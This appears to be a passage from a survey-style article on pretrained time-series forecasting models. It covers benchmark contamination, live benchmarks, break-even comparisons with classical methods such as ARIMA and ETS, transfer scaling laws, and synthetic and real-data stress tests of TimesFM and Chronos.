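That is strong evidence that these benchmarks mostly measured memory, but it doesn't show that the models can't forecast. A model that doesn't remember a value may answer the recall question with an informed guess, and the regression then removes some forecasting skill along with the memory. On the same months, dedicated forecasting models, which received only the numbers, did about as well as a rule that predicts each value from the one before. Recall therefore seems to depend on the dates and labels in a text prompt, which identify the values to remember.

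### Related series from the same period

A model can also learn about a test period from other series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the training data left out the metro. The average error on metro ridership was 439 when the bus, road and train series stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when those series ran through it.

Almost every training series in that experiment was closely related to the metro, unlike the data developers use to train a general forecaster. Meyer's team therefore ran another test with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including the Dow Jones and six stock indices from other countries, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the index data ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through the Covid crash to December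 2020. Up to the start of May, the version trained on the longer index data had an average error of 190 points, against 217 for the other, a reduction of about 12%. It did better in eight of ten runs. After that the two versions had about the same error, as expected if the advantage came from the shared shock.

But training on later data does not always improve forecasts. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used small versions of Chronos and TimesFM that other researchers had trained from scratch on financial data, with a separate model for each cutoff year. For 2010 returns, for example, they could compare a model trained on data through 2009 with models trained on data through 2010, 2011 and 2012. All the models received the same history as input. Among models trained on US returns, those trained on the later data had larger squared errors in 18 of 20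 combinations of model and horizon.

The arithmetic of squared errors shows how this can happen. Let $e$ be the error of the clean forecast, meaning the actual value minus the forecast, and let $r$ be the amount by which exposure changes the forecast. The change in mean squared error is

$$
\mathbb{E}[(e-r)^2] - \mathbb{E}[e^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[er]
$$

If a forecast is 1 point too low, raising it by half a point cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, but raising it by 3 points increases the squared error to 4. The US-trained models' revisions were large and only weakly related to the original errors. Training on global returns gave mixed results, with exposure producing a small median gain for US forecasts.

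These findings are compatible with the Covid experiment. A model that receives only numbers has to recognise the period before it can use what it learned about it, and a crash is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary month of returns. Chen and colleagues conclude that exposure makes a historical test invalid as a simulation of real-time forecasting, but doesn't by itself show that the measured accuracy is too high.

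### The same kind of data

Testing on outcomes from after a model's training rules out both kinds of contamination. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses such a test to compare 13 forecasters: four classical methods, three models fitted to each data set, and six pretrained models. Every forecast started from 1 January 2026. The seven groups of series came from five domains. The table gives the lowest average MASE for each type of method.

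| Group | Classical | Fitted to the data set | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

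The researchers ranked the methods on each series, so a few extreme errors could not decide the outcome. Pretrained models ranked first in the first five groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, although the best pretrained models did not differ significantly from it. On exchange rates, the 13 methods, including seasonal naive, did not differ significantly.

The largest gain was on weekly page views, where TimesFM-3's error was 28% lower than Theta's. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of a series' seasonal pattern nor a measure of its irregularity matched the gains. They noted that Wikipedia page views make up most of the original TimesFM's training data. They think the model had learned patterns in page views that still held in 2026.

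Some of TimesFM-3's 28% advantage over Theta probably has other causes. The researchers set the seasonal cycle of weekly data to one week, so Theta couldn't use a yearly pattern. TimesFM-3 beat the best network fitted to the page views by 11%. Chronos-2 beat Theta by 26%, nearly as much as TimesFM-3 did.

Their better evidence comes from comparing the pretrained models with each other. All six forecast the same series, so a difficult series is difficult for all of them. The researchers ranked the six on each series and subtracted the average rank of the three Chronos models from that of the two TimesFM models. A negative difference means that TimesFM ranked better. The difference was −0.53 on Wikipedia and −0.09 on the other domains. This contrast is unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-5}$), but the effect is small, as the researchers acknowledge.

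### Two problems with the January 2026 test

Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that all six pretrained models were public before 1 January 2026, so none could have trained on the outcomes. The date is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Jain and Sen announced on 31 August 2026, after the test outcomes were known. The claim that this model had not trained on the outcomes therefore depends on its documentation.

The documentation is fairly reassuring. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives November 2023 as the cutoff for Wikipedia page views and the end of 2022 for Google search trends. The other real data come from a collection that GIFT-Eval's creators released with their benchmark in 2024. The card gives no dates for "synthetic and augmented data", so a small doubt remains. The main result doesn't depend on TimesFM-3, since the previous version, TimesFM-2.5, came out in 2025 and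 beat Theta by 27% on weekly page views.

The other, more serious problem is that the Chronos models in the test probably also trained on Wikipedia data, though much less than TimesFM. The comparison between families assumes that they trained on none. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists 100,000 daily Wikipedia series among the original Chronos training data. At an average length of 2,741 values, these series contain about 270 million values, compared with roughly 100 billion page-view values for TimesFM. The training data is less clear for two of the three Chronos models in the test, because they are versions of Chronos-Bolt, and *When, Not How Much* (2026) classifies the disclosure of their training data as insufficient for nearly every data set it checked.

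More exposure could still explain TimesFM's advantage, but the detailed results only partly fit that explanation. The training data listed for Chronos include daily page views but no weekly or monthly ones, while TimesFM trained on all three. If matching the time interval mattered, TimesFM's lead should have been widest on weekly and monthly data, but it was smaller there than on daily data. On daily views, both TimesFM versions had an average rank of about 4.6 out of 13, against 5.3 for Chronos-2. On monthly views, they averaged 5.2 and 5.4, against 5.2 for Chronos-2.

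The weather results fit better with the idea that familiarity with a domain helps. Weather was the only group in which Chronos-2 had the best average rank, and its series come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that, according to Yang and colleagues, is also in the original Chronos training data. But no pretrained model beat Theta on electricity, even though the Chronos list contains several large sets of energy data. Domain familiarity may therefore help, but it isn't enough for success, and a shared domain appears not to help pretrained models of tabular data.

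The rain-gauge study can't settle this either, because both groups of gauges record American rainfall, so any general familiarity with it should benefit both and cancel out. Yang and colleagues add that it is debatable whether familiarity should count as leakage, since learning about a domain is the purpose of pretraining. A good score on page views is relevant to someone who wants to forecast page views, however the model achieved it, but it is much weaker evidence for someone forecasting hospital admissions.

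### What live benchmarks fix

Meyer and colleagues recommend letting developers train on any data and testing only on observations later than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Live benchmarks go further by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 continuously updated data sets, from river levels to cryptocurrency prices, and scores each model only on outcomes released after it joined. This keeps the test values out of the training data and prevents a model from learning about the test period from related series.

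In their first results, on the ten data sets with reliable updates, pretrained models generally ranked above four classical methods, though TimesFM-2.5, for example, had a worse average rank than ARIMA on the score for whole forecast distributions. On the same score, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked near the top on three fixed benchmarks but near the bottom of the pretrained models on the live benchmark.

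Contamination is only one possible explanation for the reversal, because the live benchmark also uses different data sets and covers a short period. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to changing conditions. Their weekly rankings make it harder to interpret, because Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are among the models that rank first in different weeks.

New data can also be easier or harder to forecast than old data for reasons unrelated to the model. Chronos predicted rainfall from June 2024 onwards more accurately than rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at the same kind of station, although it can't have trained on the later values. This difference in accuracy was about twice as large as the one between gauges inside and outside its training data. A change in accuracy on data from after a model's release is therefore poor evidence about contamination unless other methods are tested on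 the same old and new data.

The choice of competing methods limits what a live result can establish. TS-Arena, another live benchmark, lists a dozen families of pretrained models on its *Models* page, but the only statistical baselines there are naive forecasts and simple averages. These are easy to beat, and the page doesn't include ARIMA, ETS or Theta.

Live data don't guarantee an unfamiliar domain either. LiveHouse-TS includes Wikipedia page views, so TimesFM has the same possible advantage there as in the January 2026 test. Organisations that publish data continuously also tend to have older data in the training collections.

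Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME, a benchmark of 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. This makes it less likely that a model was trained on these series or similar ones. But TIME is a fixed archive, so developers can train future models on it. Even a data set collected after a model's release can contain older observations, and related series from the same years may have been in the model's training data.

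A benchmark that held out whole domains as well as dates would come closest to testing performance on unfamiliar tasks. Its designers would need to know which domains each model had trained on, but for many models the developers have published only a summary of the training data. Even a detailed list would not prove that a data set was new to the model, because the data set can be listed under another name.

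## Comparing reuse with training on the task

A pretrained forecaster can do well on a series it has never seen and still be the wrong choice, because a model fitted to that series' history might do better. The better option can depend on how much data there is. A dozen past values are too few for a fitted model to learn much, but with thousands it may pick up patterns that the pretrained network misses.

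### The break-even point

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) define the break-even point as the smallest amount of task data at which a method trained on the task matches or beats zero-shot reuse:

$$
n^* = \min\{\, n : E_{\text{trained}}(n) \le E_{\text{zero-shot}} \,\}
$$

Here $n$ is the number of past values used for training, $E_{\text{trained}}(n)$ is the error of the best classical method after training on them, and $E_{\text{zero-shot}}$ is the error of the best pretrained forecaster. On a graph of error against $n$, the zero-shot error is a horizontal line because that model doesn't train on the task. The trained method's error usually starts high and falls as $n$ grows. The break-even point is where this curve first meets the line. If it never does, the dataset has no break-even point.

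Jerome and Simon used the first 60% of each series for training and the last 20% for testing. They trained four classical methods, seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost, on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training part. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and here predicts from recent values and the calendar. The pretrained forecasters were two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three of Moirai, and Lag-Llama.

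One of their datasets is a hospital series of 84 monthly values, of which 50 are for training. The six training sizes are 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50 months. The researchers required at least 15 values to fit a classical method, so they fitted these methods only at 25 and 50 months. The best pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt, had a MASE of 1.218 at every training size. A classical method had caught up at 25 months, so $n^* = 25$, but one might have caught up earlier if the researchers had fitted the methods to fewer months. With all 50 months, ETS had a MASE of 0.831, 32% lower than Chronos-Bolt's. The 17 test months have room for only one 12-month forecast without overlap, so the result for this dataset depends on a single year.

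### Results on 30 datasets

The best pretrained model was ahead at every training size on 16 of the 30 datasets. On 6 others, a classical method overtook it with at most 5% of the training data, or between 21 and 6,324 values. On the remaining 8, a classical method needed between 20% and 100% of the data to overtake it, or between 24 and 22,177 values. The pretrained model regained the lead on two of those 8 when all the training data was used, so at that size it was ahead on 18 datasets and classical methods were ahead on 12.

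The break-even sizes are less informative than the three groups. On 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even size, including all 6 in the early group, classical methods won at the smallest size at which the researchers could fit them, so $n^*$ is only an upper limit for those datasets. On long series, most of the classical methods also could improve little with more data. Seasonal naive has no parameters to estimate, and Jerome and Simon fitted ETS and ARIMA to at most the latest 200 training values to keep the computation manageable. The wind-farm dataset has a break-even size of 6,324 values, but ARIMA, the best classical method there, was fitted to only 200 of them.

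ETS and ARIMA were also limited to seasonal cycles of at most 24 steps. Data recorded every 15 minutes has 96 steps per day, so neither method could represent its daily cycle directly. These restrictions may partly explain some of the wins for reuse on long, high-frequency series.

Jerome and Simon recommend starting with the pretrained model, without fine-tuning it, if a series has fewer than 700 training values and is at least slightly seasonal. They consider this rule robust. Ten of the datasets meet both conditions. With less than 20% of the training data, classical methods did worse than the pretrained model on four of these datasets, and the other six had too few values to fit the classical methods.

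But most forecasters would fit a classical method to all the history they had. Against a classical method fitted that way, the pretrained model was ahead on 6 of the 10 datasets covered by the rule and 12 of the 20 outside it, or 60% in both cases. The rule therefore helps only when most of the history can't be used for fitting. Jerome and Simon describe it as provisional for five of the ten datasets and advise checking the classical methods again as more data comes in. They chose the threshold of 700 after seeing these datasets and haven't validated it on others.

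Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on data from the task. The researchers mainly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning this way on all the training data cut the best model's error by over 5% on 3 datasets but raised it by over 5% on 11. The largest increases were on short series. On weekly data from the M4 competition, the best fine-tuned model had a MASE of 0.772, 52% higher than the best zero-shot model's 0.509. Overfitting is the likely cause, but the researchers used a fixed recipe of 50 to 300 training steps, and a more careful one might do less harm.

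### Trying to predict the outcome

To predict which group a new dataset belongs to without running the comparison, Jerome and Simon trained a classifier on four features that take little time to compute: the length of the series, the strength of its seasonal pattern, the size of its step-to-step changes relative to its overall variation, and how strongly its values correlate with earlier ones. They tested it on each dataset after training it on the other 29. It was right 40.0% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common group, the one where reuse stays ahead, would have been right 53.3%.

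The classifier identified none of the 6 datasets where classical methods took the lead early and only 2 of the 8 where they took it late. The six early cases were the smoothest group, perhaps because simple extrapolation is hard to beat on a smooth series. The researchers had also expected noisy series to favour classical methods, reasoning that pretraining has nothing to transfer to pure noise. No correlation between a single feature and a group remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

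Nobody should rely on such features yet, even in forecasting, where tasks are easy to describe in numbers, though 30 datasets are too few to prove the features useless. A person judging whether a language model can handle an unfamiliar legal task usually has vaguer features to go on and fewer past comparisons.

Their alternative is to run a pilot that trains the classical methods on 5–10% of the data, compares them with the pretrained model, and picks the winner. On 17 of the 20 datasets outside the under-700 rule, the side that was ahead with 10% of the data was also ahead with all of it. The other three were short series. This is encouraging but partly automatic, because ETS and ARIMA use at most 200 values, so their results on the longest series are the same at 10% and 100%.

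### What could move the break-even points

Many of the 30 datasets are collections of series. For these, Jerome and Simon took a sample, usually of up to 50 series, put them on a common scale and averaged them into one. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the individual series, a benefit that a shop forecasting each product separately doesn't get. A different method could win on the original series.

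The pretrained models also received all the history before each test date, up to their own limits, even when the classical methods had trained on only 2% of it, which is why the pretrained models' error is a flat line. This comparison suits an organisation that has a long record and wants to know how much training is worthwhile, but not one whose record is short. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) measured how a short record affects its own pretrained forecaster. Cutting the model's context from a maximum of 8,192 values to the latest 64 raised its error by 42% on hourly series and by 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four hours cover fewer than three daily cycles, whereas 64 days cover nine weekly ones. The classical methods in the break-even study also forecast from the longer history, so it is unclear whether a shorter one would favour them or the pretrained models.

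### The dispute over weak baselines

Jerome and Simon didn't tune their classical methods, and critics say much of the literature has a similar problem. Hyndman considers Christoph Bergmeir's 2024 article *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped* the strongest independent critique. According to Hyndman, Bergmeir found that papers routinely compare pretrained models with under-tuned classical methods, or with a single method when the established benchmark is an average of several. Hyndman adds that even a real gain in accuracy may not justify the cost of running the larger model.

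Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) at Amazon ran the most extensive test of this complaint in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They retrained four neural forecasters, including N-BEATS and Chronos-Bolt, using only synthetic series and Amazon's own retail data, 1.58 billion series in all, so that no test data could leak into the training data. They then compared the networks with automatic ARIMA and a simple combination of classical methods on 15 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism competitions.

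By their count, the classical methods had the lowest error on 11 of the 15 datasets. The gap between the classical methods and the best pretrained models, weighted by dataset size, was 8.2% on a score for the whole forecast distribution and 20% on MASE. The classical combination did better on quarterly tourism data, with an error of 0.075 against 0.116 for the best retrained network. The retrained Chronos-Bolt did better on daily M4 data, with 0.019 against 0.024 for both classical methods.

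This is good evidence that well-implemented classical methods are hard to beat on competition data. It is weaker evidence about the pretrained forecasters people use, because the retrained networks had seen no real data outside retail. Olivares and colleagues also tested some publicly released models, but they don't count TimesFM or the public Chronos-Bolt as zero-shot, since both had been trained on M4. The same problem affects the break-even study, in which Chronos-Bolt was the best pretrained model on the weekly and hourly M4 series.

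Reuse can also be compared with small neural networks trained on the task. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home. A network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28, compared with 4.49 for a fine-tuned version of TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters. The researchers take this as evidence for small, specialised models. However, in their zero-shot tests, which involved no training on the home's data, another pretrained forecaster, TiRex, had an error of 3.78 with the same context and horizon. If the test periods were the same, TiRex was the most accurate of the three, and the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice between reuse and training.

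Broader surveys also disagree. The announcement for the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models* describes the evidence as mixed. Pretrained models do better on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, statistical methods beat deep learning on single series in OpenTS, and networks trained on the task perform about as well as pretrained ones in FoundTS. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas found that six pretrained forecasters outperformed both statistical methods and a trained network on energy, traffic and financial data.

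### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench in late 2026

Developers of pretrained models usually answer critics with results from public benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval. The other main benchmark is fev-bench (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). It has 100 tasks, 46 of which include covariates, meaning additional information such as planned promotions or weather. Its main measure is the skill score, the average percentage by which a model reduces error compared with seasonal naive. To discourage contamination, developers must declare which datasets their model trained on, and on tasks that use those datasets the model receives Chronos-Bolt's score instead of its own.

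The table shows selected standings compiled in September 2026 by Meyer, Sole and colleagues, who built one of the models, t0-beta. TIME is the benchmark of rarely used datasets described in the previous section. Lower scores are better on GIFT-Eval and TIME, while higher scores are better on fev-bench. The scores cover the whole set of quantiles, except in the MASE column.

| Model | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, quantiles | fev-bench, skill | TIME, quantiles |
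|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.456 | 48.7% | 0.536 |
| t0-beta | 0.687 | 0.474 | 46.7% | 0.555 |
| Toto 2.0 (largest) | 0.696 | 0.476 | 44.4% | 0.539 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 47.3% | 0.556 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.728 | 0.516 | 39.3% | 0.589 |
| Seasonal naive | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

TimesFM-3 led on all three benchmarks, as Jain and Sen had reported when they released it. By mid-November it had lost first place on fev-bench. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) presents ci-proto XL, a 167-million-parameter network with a lower average error than TimesFM-3 and the other leading models, both for single-number forecasts and for quantiles. Its developers used the benchmark's validation data to adjust two constants that control the width of some of its quantile bands, so the benchmark slightly influenced its forecasts even though its weights didn't change. When a series has a strong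 trend, the software around the network also uses an old technique from ARIMA over short horizons, forecasting the changes and adding them up.

The September table leaves out classical methods, which Meyer, Sole and colleagues describe as "systematically outperformed" on these leaderboards. On GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3's quantile score of 0.456 is half automatic ARIMA's 0.912. Better tuning and averaging would reduce the classical methods' error, but they would have to halve it to match TimesFM-3. Some other comparisons use very weak baselines. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts benchmark series into eight types and ranks TimesFM-3 first on at least five of them in every group of tasks, but its simple baselines are naive forecasts and straight lines. Even the choice between these two changes the measured improvement. On one type of series, a line drawn through past values scored 0.805 relative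 to seasonal naive, so TimesFM-3's score of 0.598 is a 40% improvement on seasonal naive but only 26% on the line.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tests use different kinds of series. In the study by Olivares and colleagues, 12 of the 15 datasets are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Shchur and colleagues count only 7 such datasets among the 55 in GIFT-Eval, where most are daily or more frequent. Short series with one simple seasonal cycle suit the classical methods, while hourly series often have daily and weekly cycles that automatic ARIMA handles badly. The forecast horizons differ too. In GIFT-Eval, 42 of the 97 tasks have medium or long horizons, and Olivares and colleagues object that stretching competition data to 10 or 15 times the original horizon has little to do with real planning. A hospital planning monthly admissions should therefore give more weight to the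 competition results than an electricity company forecasting hourly demand.

The standings also give a rough idea of how out of date the break-even study may be. Chronos-Bolt, its strongest family of pretrained models, has a skill score of 38.9% on fev-bench, against 48.7% for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3's error is therefore about 16% lower, partly because it can use covariates. On 9 of the 12 datasets where a classical method won with the full training data, it led by less than 16%. A uniform 16% improvement in the pretrained models would reverse those nine results, but real improvements are uneven, and stronger classical baselines would offset some of the gain.

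### A scaling law for transfer

Researchers were measuring the value of pretraining in units of data before most of these forecasters existed. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied how much learning English helps a language model learn Python, a programming language. At OpenAI, they trained networks of many sizes on Python from scratch, and fine-tuned others on Python after training them on ordinary text. For each fine-tuned network, they worked out how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that when Python was scarce it followed a simple formula:

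$$
D_T = k\, D_F^{\,\alpha}\, N^{\,\beta}
$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters in the network. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a network with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, roughly 470 times the Python it received. Hernandez and colleagues put the ratio nearer 1,000 by reading the measured curves directly, so the formula is only a rough guide to a single case. With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ grows by only half, and the ratio falls to about 70. Pretraining therefore saves the most data, relative to the amount used for fine-tuning, when fine-tuning data is scarce. Making the network ten times larger multiplies $D_T$ by 2.4, about as much as a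 hundredfold increase in the fine-tuning data would.

Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated the formula to a network the size of GPT-3, fine-tuned on a single character of Python. They estimated that pretraining on text would be equivalent to training on 370 million characters of Python, and that pretraining on an equal mix of text and other programming languages would be equivalent to 4.1 billion. They call this speculative because the network size and amount of data are far outside the ranges they tested.

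These estimates resemble break-even points, but they compare a pretrained network with an identical network trained from scratch, which needs a great deal of data. The break-even study compares it with the best of several classical methods, one of which needed no more than 25 values on the hospital series. Pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the data a network needs, yet the network can still perform worse than a simpler method that needs little data.

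When data was plentiful, pretraining sometimes hurt performance. The smallest networks, with about a million parameters, ended up performing better when they trained on Python alone. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification because they think the pretrained weights adapt poorly to the new data. In the break-even study, by contrast, fine-tuning did the most damage on the shortest series.

Later work kept the power law for fine-tuning data but revised the rest. With a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the error on the new task as

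$$
L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E
$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the error that no amount of training can remove. The new term is $G$, the transfer gap. As pretraining increases, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero but $G$ stays. When $G$ is small, more pretraining can replace much of the task data. When it is large, only data from the task will bring the error down. The study allows that other formulas might fit better.

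Neither formula applies to zero-shot use. With no fine-tuning data, the first gives a $D_T$ of zero, and in the second $f^{-\beta}$ grows without limit. Fitting them also takes several training runs on the new task, so someone with no data from that task can't use them in place of a direct comparison.

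## Testing the model outside familiar conditions

Comparing methods on a task's own data shows which one is better under the conditions in those data. When conditions change and a forecast of a real series goes wrong, it is often unclear what changed, when it changed, or whether any method could have forecast the series well. Researchers can know this if they generate the series themselves, because they choose the rule that produces the data and when the change happens. They then hide the last values from every method. They also need to fix the methods and the error measure in advance, because a convenient choice of processes can make almost any model look good.

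### Nine known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues built such a test for TimesFM-3, using nine processes to generate the data. Automatic ARIMA can represent the average behaviour of five of them, and ETS can represent that of a sixth. Neither fits the other three: a series whose level jumps by ten times the size of the noise, growth that slows as it nears a ceiling, and demand for a product that sells in only 30% of periods. The researchers generated 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), giving 36 combinations of process and length and 7,200 series in total. Every method forecast the next 12 values of each series.

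The researchers finished the protocol 22 minutes before the first forecast, according to their own computer's clock. The earliest outside record of it dates from the next day, so readers have to take that order on trust. None of the protocol's five predictions held without qualification. For example, the researchers expected classical methods that matched the process to have their largest advantage on the shortest series, but TimesFM-3 did better there.

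The design shows exactly how each series violates a classical method's assumptions, but not how much the series differs from TimesFM-3's training data, which is partly synthetic.

The table shows each method's average MASE divided by that of the best method for the same process and length. A ratio of 1.31 means an error 31% larger than the best method's.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst ratio occurred |
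|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 values |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 values |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Growth towards a ceiling, 48 values |

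TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations and was close to the lowest in the rest. Averaging the three classical methods helped little because all three failed on the same short seasonal series, although averaging is usually a safe choice.

Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst ratio as a summary after seeing the results, and it depends heavily on which methods are compared. In a later version with randomly drawn parameters, the classical methods had to test for a seasonal cycle instead of being given its length. The lowest worst ratio among these methods was 1.58, compared with 1.55 for TimesFM-3. Automatic ARIMA had not improved, but seasonal naive no longer had the cycle length that had made it the best method on the shortest seasonal series, so the other methods were measured against a lower standard.

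Pretrained forecasters in general do not have this bounded worst case either. On the original series, the worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

### What a broad prior guarantees

The Bayesian account of averaging over learned processes suggests how one forecaster could avoid large failures. Suppose an ideal averaging forecaster starts with a weight of $w_k$ on process $k$. The probability it gives to a whole series $y_{1:T}$ is a weighted sum over all its processes, so it is at least $w_k$ times the probability under process $k$ alone. Taking logarithms gives

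$$
-\log p(y_{1:T}) \;\le\; -\log p_k(y_{1:T}) + \log\frac{1}{w_k}
$$

The left side is the forecaster's log loss, which is low when the forecaster gave a high probability to what happened. If the forecaster initially gave the true process a weight of 1%, the total penalty for not knowing which process was the true one is at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6, whether the series has 24 values or 2,000. If a forecaster assumes a single process and that assumption is wrong, its penalty has no such limit.

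However, a model with a broad prior should usually lose to a method that starts with the right process, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true process. Ebrahim and colleagues tested this by giving ARIMA the correct form and leaving it only the parameters to estimate. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations. Automatic ARIMA also has to choose the form, and with 24 values this raised its error by 10–14% on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes. On the simplest of these, the increase was enough to make automatic ARIMA less accurate than TimesFM-3, although ARIMA with the correct form had been more accurate.

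On the seasonal ARIMA series, automatic ARIMA's error stayed 21–24% below TimesFM-3's as the history grew from 48 values to 200. If TimesFM-3 were an ideal averaging forecaster with this process among its options, the average gap per value should have shrunk, because the total penalty has a limit. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to MASE, the error measure used here, but the result suggests that TimesFM-3 is not such a forecaster.

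The seasonal pattern in these series drifts from year to year, and TimesFM-3 may have trained on few series like that. Even seasonal naive, which copies the latest cycle, did better than TimesFM-3 at every length. The missing cycle length is probably not the main problem, because TimesFM-3's error rose in seven of eight seasonal combinations when the researchers supplied the time of year as an extra input.

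### A forecast decline on a flat series

The guarantee is useless if the true process has no weight, and a wrong process can have a lot of weight. Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the series with a horizon of 48 steps. In the longest growth series, the curve had already flattened near its ceiling of 200 when the forecast began, but all three pretrained models in this test forecast a fall. By the last step, the average forecast was 146 from Chronos-2, 128 from TimesFM-3 and 98 from TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive.

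The models may have learned from page views that a quantity that rises steeply and levels off often falls afterwards, as attention to a news story does. Applying that pattern to a saturated market would produce poor forecasts. The experiment can't confirm this explanation.

At long horizons, TimesFM-3 had weaknesses beyond growth towards a ceiling. With that process left out, its worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, against 1.41 for automatic ARIMA, although TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median combination. TimesFM-3 had the smaller worst case only for about the first two years of monthly steps.

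For the product that rarely sells, TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than the general classical methods, but a forecast of zero in every period did better still. MASE is lowest on average for a forecast of the median, which is zero or close to it when 70% of periods have no sales. The low MASE therefore hid a bias toward forecasts that were too low, and a shop that used them to order stock would repeatedly run out. Using the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the forecast removed most of that bias.

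The simulation is a poor guide to which real series TimesFM-3 will forecast badly. The researchers matched 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition to the simulated series most like them, and used the matches to predict how well TimesFM-3 would do compared with automatic ARIMA. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06, and the predictions were no more accurate than making the same prediction for every series.

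### Failures on real data

In the test on 101 macroeconomic series, a few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average error. Ebrahim and colleagues trace them to series in which the model extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. On the flat growth curve, it had forecast a reversal that did not happen, so a simple correction that strengthened or weakened the trend in its forecasts would not fix both errors.

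Electricity prices depend on weather, fuel costs and demand, so past prices alone are often not enough to forecast them. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) compares four pretrained forecasters with general methods and three methods designed for electricity markets. On data from a 2014 competition, the best pretrained model came eighth among the original entries. On hourly prices from 2025, Chronos-2 had an average error of 4.70 using only past prices, slightly worse than automatic ARIMA's 4.64. When it also received data such as demand, solar generation and fuel prices, its error fell to 4.11, compared with 4.20 for the best specialised method. Averaging those two methods' forecasts gave an error of 3.92, the lowest in the study.

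Pan and Ezzat conclude that the performance of pretrained models depends critically on covariates. That was true of Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, but covariates changed the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by less than 1%, so supplying the missing information helps only if the model can use it. Chronos-2 with covariates also forecast price spikes well, but they count the highest and lowest 5% of the year's prices as spikes, so many of those hours were probably not far outside what had happened before.

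The pretrained models failed most clearly on cloud computing data. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) reports tests on requests to four Huawei data centres, a kind of data none of the models had trained on. Seasonal naive and a simple linear model, refitted every 200 steps, had the lowest errors on every data set and at every horizon. Seasonal naive's MASE was typically half that of TimesFM. A model that had learned to copy the last cycle reliably would not have lost to seasonal naive by so much. The models tested date from early 2025, and later ones may do better.

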